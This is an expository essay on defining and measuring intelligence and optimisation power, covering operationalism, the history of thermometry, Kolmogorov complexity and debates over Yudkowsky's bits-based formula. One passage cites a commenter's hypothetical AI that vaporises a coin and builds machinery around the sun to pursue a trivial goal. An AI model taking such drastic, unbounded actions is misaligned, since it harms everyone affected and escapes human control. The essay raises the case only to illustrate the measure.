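# Measuring intelligence and optimisation power: definitions that can be applied and definitions that cannot be computed

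## Defining a quantity and measuring it

Researchers who compare people, animals and machines use "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to reach goals in many different situations. Optimisation power is a narrower idea, defined as how unlikely a result at least as good as the one achieved would be if nothing were optimising. Both have exact definitions and practical tests, but the tests mostly do not match the definitions. Some of the definitions cover any system but give a value that no computer could calculate. Many of the tests produce a score within hours, though researchers do not fully agree on what it measures.

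An *operational definition* fixes a quantity by the procedure that measures it, while a *theoretical definition* fixes it by its place in a theory, whether or not anyone can measure it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a theoretical definition of machine intelligence but hoped for one that would also be operational, "formally expressed, objective, and practically realisable as an effective intelligence test". They begin with the psychologist R. L. Gregory's complaint that there are innumerable intelligence tests but no certainty about what they measure.

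### Operational definitions and the objection to them

Percy Bridgman was a Harvard physicist who created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. All existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to find another way to know what pressure he had reached, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). This problem and his reading of Einstein led him to a view called operationalism. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". To find the length of a house, you lay a rod along it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod up to the mark, and count how often you do this. For Bridgman, the concept of length contains nothing more than this procedure. Newton's absolute time, which flows on regardless of anything external, has no such procedure, so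 Bridgman thought it was better to call it meaningless than non-existent.

Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that different measuring operations, strictly speaking, measure different quantities, which ought to have different names. A surveyor who sights along beams of light to measure a large field is measuring a different quantity from someone who uses a rod, and the distance to a star is a third. He let physicists use the one word "length" where two procedures give the same numbers over the range in which both work, but only as a convenience, and he warned that better experiments might some day reveal a difference between the numbers.

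Psychology had its own version four years earlier, when the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." He had evidence that the tests measured something stable, since people who repeat a test cannot change their scores much, and a second test ranks them in about the same order. Boring offered this definition as a narrow starting point, to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

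The definition also made it hard to see what evidence could count against the tests. Critics complained that the tests penalised people who work slowly but accurately. Boring replied that intelligence is something like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it and their accuracy is a different ability. Competent army surgeons had scored low, which he took to mean only that they had become competent relatively late.

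The standard objection to operationalism, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, is that if a quantity is nothing more than what a procedure defines, the procedure is automatically valid. A second procedure that gives different numbers defines a second quantity rather than measuring the first one badly, so no test could be a bad test of intelligence. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that science would end up with an endless supply of lengths and temperatures, when its aim is to connect many observations through few concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both arguments, along with Bridgman's admission in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context. Psychologists now discuss the problem as construct validity, the question of whether a score measures the attribute it is supposed to measure, which makes sense only if the attribute is more than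 the score.

Boring did not fully keep to his definition either. In the same article, he describes intelligence as measurable "roughly although not very finely" and says that no test measures it alone, since each test also draws on some special ability such as arithmetic. Both remarks imply that a score can differ from the intelligence it is meant to measure. He suggested that intelligence is a common factor that explains why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. That is a small theory of intelligence, and under it the tests only estimate the common factor.

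### Temperature as a worked case

People used thermometers long before anyone had a satisfactory theory of what the readings measured. One simple way to make a thermometer is to mark the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divide the interval evenly. But liquids expand in different patterns, so thermometers made this way with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 and disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26, according to a table from Hasok Chang's history of thermometry reproduced in NYU lecture slides. An operationalist would say that the three thermometers measure three different quantities. A conventionalist would pick one liquid as the standard, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist would hold that at most one of the three can be right, but would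 then have to find out which, and checking a thermometer seems to require already knowing the temperature.

The French physicist Victor Regnault found a partial way round this in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. At high temperatures, changing the type of glass could shift a mercury thermometer's reading by more than 5°C. By contrast, varying the density of the air in air thermometers made their readings differ by only about 0.3°C, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, but it did not prove them correct, since a whole family of instruments can share an error.

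Ordinary knowledge is sometimes enough to expose a bad measure. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877°F for his air-furnace. The chemist John Daniell objected that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as anyone who works with silver crucibles knows, so its melting point could not be four and a half times the temperature of red heat, as Wedgwood's figures implied. Daniell had no finished theory of temperature, only a few rough connections between temperature, fuel and melting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these connections to argue that a concept can have meaning beyond the procedure used to measure it, even before a theory supplies that meaning.

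In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* that practical thermometry was already good enough for the most accurate investigations. But he still wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, such as mercury or air. By 1854 he had defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one of them to the heat that it gives out at the other. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so the definition did not come with a usable procedure for measuring temperature.

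Modern thermometry gives the theoretical quantity and the practical one separate symbols. The theoretical one is *T*, thermodynamic temperature. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures sets out how its unit works in BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019): the kelvin follows from fixing the Boltzmann constant *k*, which converts temperature into energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This does not commit anyone to a particular experiment. One route goes through the speed of sound *u* in an ideal gas,

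*u*² = γ*kT*/*m*,

where *m* is the average mass of a molecule and γ is a ratio of heat capacities, equal to 5/3 for a gas of single atoms. Experimenters find *u* from the frequencies at which a gas-filled cavity resonates, and then extrapolate to zero pressure, because real gases approach the ideal only in that limit.

Such methods demand a high level of expertise, and most are very slow and need expensive equipment (Gaiser, Fellmuth and Gavioso, 2022, *2022 Update for the Differences Between Thermodynamic Temperature and ITS-90*). Laboratories therefore mostly use the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which assigns values to reproducible states, such as the freezing points of pure metals, and prescribes the instruments and equations for temperatures in between. This is an operational definition in Bridgman's sense, and the quantity it defines has its own name, *T*₉₀, as his view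 requires. The assigned values are treated as exact while the scale is in force, even if later research shows that they are biased.

Later research has revealed the gap between thermodynamic temperature, *T*, and temperature on the ITS-90 scale, *T*₉₀. BIPM's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90* lists the gap at points from 4.2 to 1,358 kelvin. Close to the boiling point of water it is 9.74 millikelvin, with a standard uncertainty of 0.6 millikelvin. At the freezing point of silver it is 46.2 millikelvin, with a standard uncertainty of 14 millikelvin. These figures are credible because the evidence comes from methods that rely on different physics. Gaiser and colleagues combine measurements of the speed of sound in gases with measurements of their pressure and of their electrical and optical properties, and a fault in one apparatus is unlikely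 to produce an error of the same size in all the others.

We can ask three things of any proposed measure of intelligence or optimisation: what quantity it defines, what procedure estimates that quantity, and how we know the size of the error. Thermometry has an answer to each. If intelligence is defined as whatever the tests measure, the quantity and the procedure are the same, so there is no separate quantity for a test result to be wrong about. A formal definition with no procedure answers only the first question. Vadinský (2018), in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, reviews the formal definitions separately from the practical tests that researchers have built on them, and notes that even the test he rates highest has several known limitations.

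### Probability in bits

Several of the formal definitions express improbability in bits. Each bit is one halving of probability, so an outcome with probability *p* measures −log₂ *p* bits. Heads on a fair coin measures 1 bit. Ten heads in a row has a probability of one in 1,024 and measures 10 bits. A one-in-a-million event measures just under 20 bits, and one particular ordering of a shuffled pack of cards about 226. The bits of independent events add because their probabilities multiply. A 20-bit result is therefore 1,024 times as improbable as a 10-bit result, though it is easy to misread it as twice as improbable.

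The figure also depends on what one assumes about the source. Ten heads in a row carries 10 bits if the coin is fair, but only about 1.5 bits if the coin lands heads 90% of the time.

Bits also measure the length of descriptions. Picking out one item from 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers, which can be written as a string of ten binary digits.

### Quantities that no program can compute

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, since one line of code prints it. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random. The shortest program that produces the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly not much shorter than one that lists every flip. Program length depends on the programming language, or *reference machine*. Switching to another language changes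 the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages, but for short strings that number can exceed the complexity itself.

A quantity is *computable* if some program always finishes and gives its value, or gives it to whatever accuracy one requests. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and the proof is short. Suppose that a program C could compute it. Then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, applies C to each, and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. The second program is just C plus a few lines, say 50,000 bits altogether. It therefore prints, with 50,000 bits, a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so C cannot exist. (If C is itself longer than a million bits, choose a larger threshold; writing down a larger number costs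 only a few more bits.)

One can still approach the value from above, because any program that prints the string gives an upper bound. If a compression tool shrinks a million-bit file to 400,000 bits, the complexity of the file is at most 400,000 bits plus the length of the decompressor. A systematic search runs all possible programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has so far printed the string and stopped. The recorded length never increases and eventually reaches the true value, but in general nobody can tell when it has. A shorter program may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure decides whether a running program will ever stop.

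Lower bounds are much harder to establish. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, so nearly all long strings are close to incompressible. Yet Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that every fixed, sound proof system has a limit, in bits, above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. A measurement of *T*₉₀ has a margin of error on both sides, whereas the size of a compressed file can only overestimate a string's complexity, in general by an unknown amount.

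An uncomputable quantity is different from one that would just take too long to compute. Whether White can force a win at chess is computable, because the game is finite and a program could in principle work backwards through every position. Nobody has done this, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions. Draughts, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, was once out of reach too, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team showed that perfect play leads to a draw. Faster computers and better search methods help with this sort of problem. They can also improve an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, but they cannot provide a general method for proving that the bound is exact.

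Adding a time limit to the definition of Kolmogorov complexity gives a quantity that can be computed. An exhaustive search can find the shortest program that prints a string within a million steps, because each candidate can be run for that long and checked. The search is impractical for long programs, since there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, but it would eventually finish. The length it finds is larger than the Kolmogorov complexity whenever the shortest program that prints the string takes more than a million steps.

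Definitions of intelligence face much the same choice. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent. Their measure, universal intelligence, scores an agent across all computable environments and uses Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed, to weight each environment. Using a fixed list of tasks or limiting running time makes the score possible to compute, but the score then measures a different quantity, and how much that quantity differs from the original has to be established separately.

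## Optimisation power as the improbability of a result

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the definition of optimisation power in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Calculating it requires only a ranking of the possible outcomes and a probability for each one, not Kolmogorov complexity, so it can be done by hand for a small problem.

His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a car. Even reshuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave the car without a working one. The Corolla is not optimal, since better cars are possible, but only a tiny fraction of arrangements are at least as good, and optimisation power measures how small that fraction is.

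### Calculating the score

To calculate it, rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best by the optimiser's own preferences. Give each outcome its baseline probability, meaning the probability it would have if nothing were optimising. Add up the probabilities of the outcome that actually happened and of every outcome ranked equal to it or higher. Then convert the total to bits:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome ranked at least as high as *x*).

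The baseline P is an input that the person doing the measuring has to choose, and a different choice gives a different score.

Suppose a fair coin flip sets each of 20 switches to on or off, and a program then tries to get as many on as possible. It finishes with 17 on. There are 1,140 settings with exactly 17 switches on, 190 with 18, 20 with 19 and one with all 20, so 1,351 of the 1,048,576 possible settings are at least as good as the result. Coin flips alone would do this well about once in 776 attempts, which corresponds to 9.6 bits of optimisation power.

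| Switches on | Settings at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 21,700 | 5.6 |
| 17 | 1,351 | 9.6 |
| 18 | 211 | 12.3 |
| 19 | 21 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 20.0 |

The sum has to include the outcomes that are better than the one achieved. Each setting of the switches has a probability of one in 1,048,576, so a formula that used only the probability of the exact setting would give 20 bits to every result, including the one with all the switches off.

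### Properties of the score

Only the ranking of outcomes affects the measure. If the 18th switch were worth a million pounds and the others a penny each, having 17 switches on would still count as 9.6 bits. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described this as a weakness. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he did not think such an AI was one to fear. A commenter replied that this only shows that there is little room for improvement in that direction. Another pointed out that if half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to get there, and a hundred more bits add almost nothing. Both replies seem to me to explain correctly what the number means, but they also imply that it cannot be used to predict how much an optimiser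 will change the world.

A ranking is also not enough when the outcome is uncertain. It can place 20 switches above 17 and 17 above 14 without showing whether a certain 17 is better than an even chance of 14 or 20. That requires a utility function, which measures how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky then counts plans instead of outcomes, and asks what share of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. The person measuring needs to know what each plan is likely to lead to. If the optimiser knows this better than they do, they will underestimate its power, and the main sign will be that its plans keep turning out better than they expected.

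The goal limits how high anyone can score, however capable they are. On the switches, the maximum is 20 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to power an endless check that the coin is gone. It has still exerted no more than about one bit of optimisation power, because the coin would probably have landed tails half the time anyway.

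Bits from independent problems add exactly if an overall result counts as "at least as good" only when it is at least as good on every problem. If success on one problem can make up for failure on another, the sum is usually too high. For example, if each switch is treated as its own problem, a switch is worth 1 bit when it is on and nothing when it is off, so 17 switches on are worth 17 bits. This is the improbability of those particular 17 switches all being on. The figure of 9.6 bits comes from ranking outcomes only by how many switches are on.

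Luck earns bits too. In a continuous space without ties, a random draw lands in the best tenth of outcomes a tenth of the time, in the best hundredth a hundredth of the time, and so on. The tail probability *q* of a random draw is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its average score is

∫₀¹ −log₂ *q* d*q* = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

Ties lower the average to about 1.18 bits for the 20 switches and half a bit for a single switch. The correction is small for one result but builds up when scores are added. A system that acts at random on a hundred separate continuous problems scores about 144 bits in total.

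So one result is a noisy measure of the system that produced it. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader considered a robot that works on a puzzle with eight equally likely states. If the robot always reaches the best state, it scores 3 bits per round, or 6 bits after two rounds, although it has not improved. A less reliable robot reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once, for 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits over three rounds. The commenter suggested using the original formula for the optimisation exerted on one occasion and defining an optimiser's power as its average score over the results it tends to produce. Three rounds give an estimate of 7/3 bits for the less reliable robot, but this estimate could be far off if those rounds were unlucky.

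### Surprise and evidence

Yudkowsky also reads the score as how surprised you would be by a result this good if you believed no optimiser was around. He says this "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimiser.

A commenter objected that this repeats the mistake behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, and the optimisation score is the same sort of tail probability on a logarithmic scale. Evidence depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual result is with and without an optimiser. If we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times.

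The switches show how much this can matter. Exactly 17 switches end up on by chance 0.11% of the time. An optimiser that gets each switch on 90% of the time ends with exactly 17 on 19% of the time, so the result is about 175 times as likely with this optimiser as by chance. An optimiser that succeeds with each switch 99% of the time rarely leaves as many as three off. It ends with exactly 17 on 0.096% of the time, so the same 9.6-bit result is slightly less likely with this optimiser than by chance.

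The psychologist Lakens (2015) describes the same phenomenon in ordinary experiments. A study may be sensitive enough that a real effect gives a p-value below 0.05 in 99% of cases and below 0.01 in 95%. Only 4% of p-values then fall between 0.01 and 0.05, the same share as when there is no effect, so a "significant" result in that range is no evidence either way.

Yudkowsky argues for likelihood ratios over significance tests in *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, and likelihood ratios partly support his reading of the optimisation score. If we learn only that at least 17 switches are on, the evidence for an optimiser is at most 776 to 1, or 9.6 bits, and it reaches that only if the optimiser was certain to do at least this well. The score is therefore an upper limit on the evidence from that fact. The commenter noted a more favourable case, in which an optimiser is equally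 likely to achieve any number of bits. Each further bit then doubles the odds that an optimiser was at work, but this relies on an assumption about optimisers that does not follow from the formula.

### Exact values and the claim to be a standard

Yudkowsky did not present the formula as a practical test. In *Optimization*, he said that exact measurement is impossible for domains "outside the small and formal". In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he listed an operational test for measuring intelligence among the things he wanted from a definition, and said that his own definition "essentially tosses this out the window". He still thought the formula was useful as a "gold standard", just as exact Bayesian updating is a standard for reasoning methods that only approximate it.

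This claim holds up well on small formal problems. Once someone has fixed the ranking and the baseline over a finite set of outcomes, a program can compute the score by going through the outcomes and adding up the probabilities. When there are too many outcomes to list, a little reasoning sometimes gives the answer. A commenter named Toby proposed the task of printing 10 million bits in which every bit is the same as the one before. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a success scores exactly 9,999,999 bits. Anyone with a method for estimating optimisation power could test it on cases like this to see how large its errors are.

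For the Corolla, however, nobody has a probability for every arrangement of 10²⁹ atoms, or a ranking of those arrangements. If two engineers choose different baselines and get 10²⁰ bits and 10²⁵ bits, neither has made an error, because the formula does not define a single value, even one to approximate, until they agree on the inputs.

Even if we agreed on the inputs, we would still have to check the answer. We can check a forecaster who does not do exact Bayesian updating by seeing whether about 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance happen. The equivalent check for optimisation power is to remove the optimiser, run the system many times and count how often the result is at least as good. This is easy with 20 switches, where one run in 776 should succeed. But a 100-bit result would take about 10³⁰ runs on average to appear once, so we have to estimate its probability by some method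 other than counting.

I think the formula therefore counts as a standard where the problem already specifies the ranking and baseline, as in a puzzle or a search over computer programs of fixed length. For cars and economies, it is roughly like Kelvin's absolute temperature before anyone had worked out how to measure it, except that the formula also leaves the ranking and baseline open, while Kelvin's definition had no such gaps.

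An argument about optimisation power can be useful without measuring it. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* examines when training would produce a model that itself searches for good actions. Part of its case is the hypothesis that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimisation power, which either the training process or the trained model has to supply. Without a measurement of that minimum, the argument can't show how close a particular model is to it.

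### The dispute over effort

The formula doesn't include time, memory or the number of attempts. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, objected at once that if you ignore these, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. He later complained that the word "power" suggests something useful, while the formula gives "a brain-dead algorithm full marks".

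He is right about the 20 switches. A program that tests 1,000 settings a second can try them all in under 18 minutes, and it scores 20 bits. A slightly better program flips one switch at a time and keeps the change if the count goes up. It needs only 21 tests, including one of the starting position, and also scores 20 bits.

Shane Legg, who had proposed universal intelligence with Marcus Hutter the year before, made a related objection in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure is deceptive. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero, where enlarging the space can raise the score as high as one likes without making the problem harder.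 Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a "powerful mind" in any reasonable sense.

Yudkowsky replied that they were conflating how much effort a problem seems to take, the optimisation power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used to do so. What seems trivial depends on how clever you already are. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took one large effort from its programmers, who could then win any number of games by pressing a button. Yudkowsky thought we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, which was optimising during every game, rather than with the programmers. Similarly, Toby's 10 million identical bits look easy to produce because we immediately think of a short program that prints them. Someone who could only submit random strings to a black box that answers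 "yes" or "no" would find them harder to produce than a pleasant-sounding music file of the same length, because many more strings would count as pleasant.

That last point is correct, but only because the black box answers yes or no. Another commenter pointed out that if the box returned a grade instead, a program could improve the string a little at a time, and the identical bits would again be far easier to find than the music. The number of good strings and the score for finding one are the same with either box, because the formula measures how hard a problem is for random guessing, which cannot use a grade. Legg's objection still holds if the score is meant to rank minds, as in Yudkowsky's first post, which offered the formula as a way "to quantify the power of a mind".

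Armstrong answered Tyler's objection in the 2012 discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*. He argued that the formula already accounts for the resources a system uses, because it scores the result the system actually achieves. In his example, an AI that will be smashed in a year unless it produces something scores zero if it spends the year on an unfinished exhaustive search. Tyler largely conceded this, but said the limits have to be stated somewhere, since ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it get different scores. Armstrong agreed that an algorithm on its own has no score, because the score belongs to a whole system, which he described as "agent+code+hardware+power available".

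In a continuous space, the best of *N* random tries scores on average about log₂ *N* + 0.83 bits when *N* is large, so one more bit takes twice as many tries. At 1,000 tries a second, blind search averages 10.8 bits after a second, 27 after a day and 36 after a year. If there are 200 switches instead of 20, a perfect result is worth 200 bits. The program that flips one switch at a time finds it in 201 tests, while blind search would need about 10⁶⁰. So Armstrong's answer works whenever the problem is large compared with the time available. Tyler's objection still holds for small problems, where exhaustive search finishes before the deadline.

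A commenter in the same thread gave an example that does not depend on deadlines, comparing subtraction with Boolean satisfiability. Subtraction means finding the number that gives a certain total when added to another number. Boolean satisfiability means finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. A random guess can be given the same chance of success in both. If only one string of 100 binary digits is the correct answer to the subtraction, and only one assignment of 100 variables makes the formula true, each solution is worth 100 bits. Subtraction takes about a hundred simple steps, but no known algorithm solves every satisfiability problem efficiently. The commenter did not see the use of a definition under which a calculator program is as powerful as a machine that could solve them all.

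Armstrong's reply does not remove this difficulty, because both systems finish in time and both results score 100 bits. Giving each system both tasks would distinguish them. The satisfiability solver can also do subtraction if the problem is written as a logical formula, but the calculator cannot solve the satisfiability problem. Distinguishing the two therefore requires a set of problems as well as a score for each result.

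### Efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence

Yudkowsky did not change the formula, but included both effort and variety in his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". An intelligent system gets improbably good results in many different areas while using little time, computing power or material. By this standard, natural selection is a powerful optimiser but not an intelligent one. It produced the butterfly, which human engineers could not, but only through billions of years of trial and error across whole ecosystems.

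The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, took up the phrase. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) uses it to explain general intelligence, then offers several possible operational definitions, presumably because the phrase does not specify a test. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, restates the phrase as "optimization power divided by resources used", but admits that this is still imprecise.

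Taken literally, the division gives the wrong ranking even in the switch example. The program that flips one switch at a time scores 20 bits with 21 tests, or 0.95 bits per test. A program that sets the switches at random, tests the result once and stops averages 1.18 bits per test, so the ratio rates it as more intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that "simply 'dividing by the resources used' makes little sense". He suggested a production function instead, which describes how a system's output on a task changes with each of its inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky accepted the criticism of the ratio and added an example. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are the same. But the second mind is probably much better designed, because a blind search would need about a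 trillion times as many tries to go from 40 bits to 80.

He was not satisfied with production functions either. Economists can add up different inputs because markets put prices on them, but a mind's memory and processing speed have no such prices. If a system would give up two units of processing for one of memory, an observer cannot tell whether memory is worth twice as much or whether the system uses its processor badly. The observer also cannot use an economy's internal prices to measure its intelligence, because a more intelligent economy might set different prices.

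Yudkowsky said that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This ordering correctly places human engineers above natural selection if, as Yudkowsky thought, they would far outdo it given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. It also correctly ranks the two switch programs, because the one that flips switches in turn nearly always wins when each is allowed 21 tests. However, some pairs of systems have no ranking. If one chess program is stronger with a second per move and another is stronger with an hour per move, neither ranks as more intelligent.

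One could also measure optimisation power in bits per second. Richard Kennaway considered this in the comments on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's article, but noted that the score would then be proportional to clock speed, and "you can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding ..."

Another question is which resources to count. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Counting the money as a resource deals with this case. It is harder to say whether to count the password, which is knowledge, like any fact that Einstein knew. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises the same problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He points out that if intelligence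 is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel built efficiency into a formal definition in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), starting from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence instead of from bits. His "pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, with each goal and environment weighted by how likely it is. An "efficient" version adjusts this for the computing resources the agent uses. The paper also describes how to estimate both quantities from observations of a real system, and gives a separate measure of how general the system is.

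This deals with the calculator more directly than Yudkowsky's phrase does, since an agent that can only subtract will fail at most of the goals in any reasonably varied set. The adjustment for resources can still mislead if it means dividing by the resources used. Suppose one agent achieves half of its goals with one unit of computing and another achieves nearly all of them with ten. The first would score about five times higher, although a user who cared about the results and had computing to spare would choose the second. The ranking also depends on how the goals are weighted, and the calculator would rank higher if arithmetic had more weight and logic had less.

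## Choosing the baseline and finding the goal

The score of 9.6 bits for 17 switches out of 20 assumes that, without the program, coin flips would have set the switches. Suppose each switch has a weak spring, so that it is on 70% of the time when nobody touches it. Seventeen or more are then on about once in nine attempts, and the same result scores only 3.2 bits, although the program has done nothing differently. Watching the optimiser does not show which baseline to use or how to rank the outcomes.

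### Candidates for the baseline

The simplest baseline treats all states as equally likely. It requires no knowledge of how the system behaves, but it depends on what counts as a state. If someone records only how many of the 20 switches are on, there are 21 possible states instead of 1,048,576. Four of them are at least as good as having 17 switches on, so that result measures 2.4 bits.

Another option is the system's passive behaviour, meaning what it does when left alone, as with the springs. This baseline must account for any connections between the switches as well as how often each one is on. If one master switch turns all 20 on or all 20 off with equal probability, each is on half the time, as with coin flips, but 17 or more are on in half of all cases.

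*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several formulas, uses a "default distribution", which it describes as our beliefs about the outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The score can be infinite when the result of the default action is certain. For example, if the default is to leave the switches alone and 16 are already on, the baseline probability of 17 or more is zero, so reaching 17 gives an infinite score. Giving every outcome a small probability avoids this, but the score then depends on the size of that probability. One in a thousand gives about 10 bits, and one in a million gives about 20.

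| Baseline | Chance of 17 or more on | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting equally likely | 1 in 776 | 9.6 |
| Each switch on 70% of the time | 1 in 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Every count from 0 to 20 equally likely | 4 in 21 | 2.4 |
| One master switch for all 20 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Switches left alone with 16 on | 0 | infinite |

The baseline can also be whatever an observer believes would happen without the optimiser. This works for any system, including one that nobody can switch off. But a commenter on the 2023 post thought it left the whole problem unsolved. To say that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert than in Berkeley, you must already know a good deal about what makes a taco hard to get, and the score was supposed to measure something close to that.

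### Forgetting the optimiser

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, used an example of Yudkowsky's to raise a further difficulty with using the observer's beliefs as the baseline. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. A baseline in which the car turns at random at every junction gives your friend credit for getting you there. But if the baseline is what you actually believe, and you think arrival is 99% likely, arriving counts as only about 0.01 bits of optimisation.

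To get the intended baseline, you have to forget that your friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else you know about cars and streets. Demski suspected that any algorithm for this would need a way to detect agents in order to determine what to forget. If so, the formula could check whether something we had already picked out is an optimiser, but it could not find optimisers.

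One reply is that people forget in this way all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, you imagine what a typical person would have done in the same situation. This is a reasonable comparison, but a typical driver would also have reached the airport, so the score now measures how much better your friend is than other drivers. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggested that many people said AI had made no progress partly because they made a similar shift and measured from their own level of intelligence.

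Demski's objection is more serious in some cases than in others. A robot in a room has clear boundaries, and we can remove it. It's hard to say what removing natural selection would mean, since there would be no organisms left to compare.

### Surprise, or a fact about the world

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to putting beliefs into the measure at all. He argued that an optimisation algorithm is still an optimisation algorithm even if its author knows exactly where it will end up.

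Another commenter cited Yudkowsky's reading of the score as how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they believed no optimiser was present. Learning more about the optimiser doesn't change that baseline. In one example from the discussion, a robot tidies a room. If you think an untouched room has a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy, the robot scores 11 bits for a tidy room. If you become more confident that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, its score goes up.

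This answers Baker's example, but critics in the thread objected more broadly that the baseline consists of things that did not happen, and that their probabilities depend on an observer's beliefs. Suppose a second observer thinks there is a one in four chance that a cleaner would have come. She gives the robot 2 bits, although she and the first observer agree about everything that happened in the room. One critic compared this to saying that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about them.

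The best answer in the thread was to run a controlled experiment on the same messy room, with and without the robot. The two observers can then settle their disagreement, because the frequency without the robot is a fact about rooms. But an empty room, a room with the robot switched off and a room where the robot moves at random could all give different frequencies, so a score in bits means little without a description of the control condition.

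### Any behaviour fits some goal

Even if we agree on a baseline, we can't identify a system's goal just by finding one that fits what happened. If we flip a coin 30 times and rank the resulting sequence above all others, the coin achieves 30 bits of optimisation, whatever the sequence was. More generally, every system is a perfect optimiser under a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else.

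A commenter on the 2023 post gave a similar example, in which the best outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the worse outcomes include a vast number of ways to break them. Everything achieves this goal perfectly. A sensible baseline fixes this case, because the laws would have held anyway, so the score is zero. The baseline doesn't help with the coin, whose sequence really was a one-in-a-billion event.

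Yudkowsky's remedy in *Measuring Optimization Power* is to ascribe a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. The description must state the goal, how good the system is at achieving it, and whatever else is needed to reconstruct the events, and still be shorter than a list of the events. For the coin, stating the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter.

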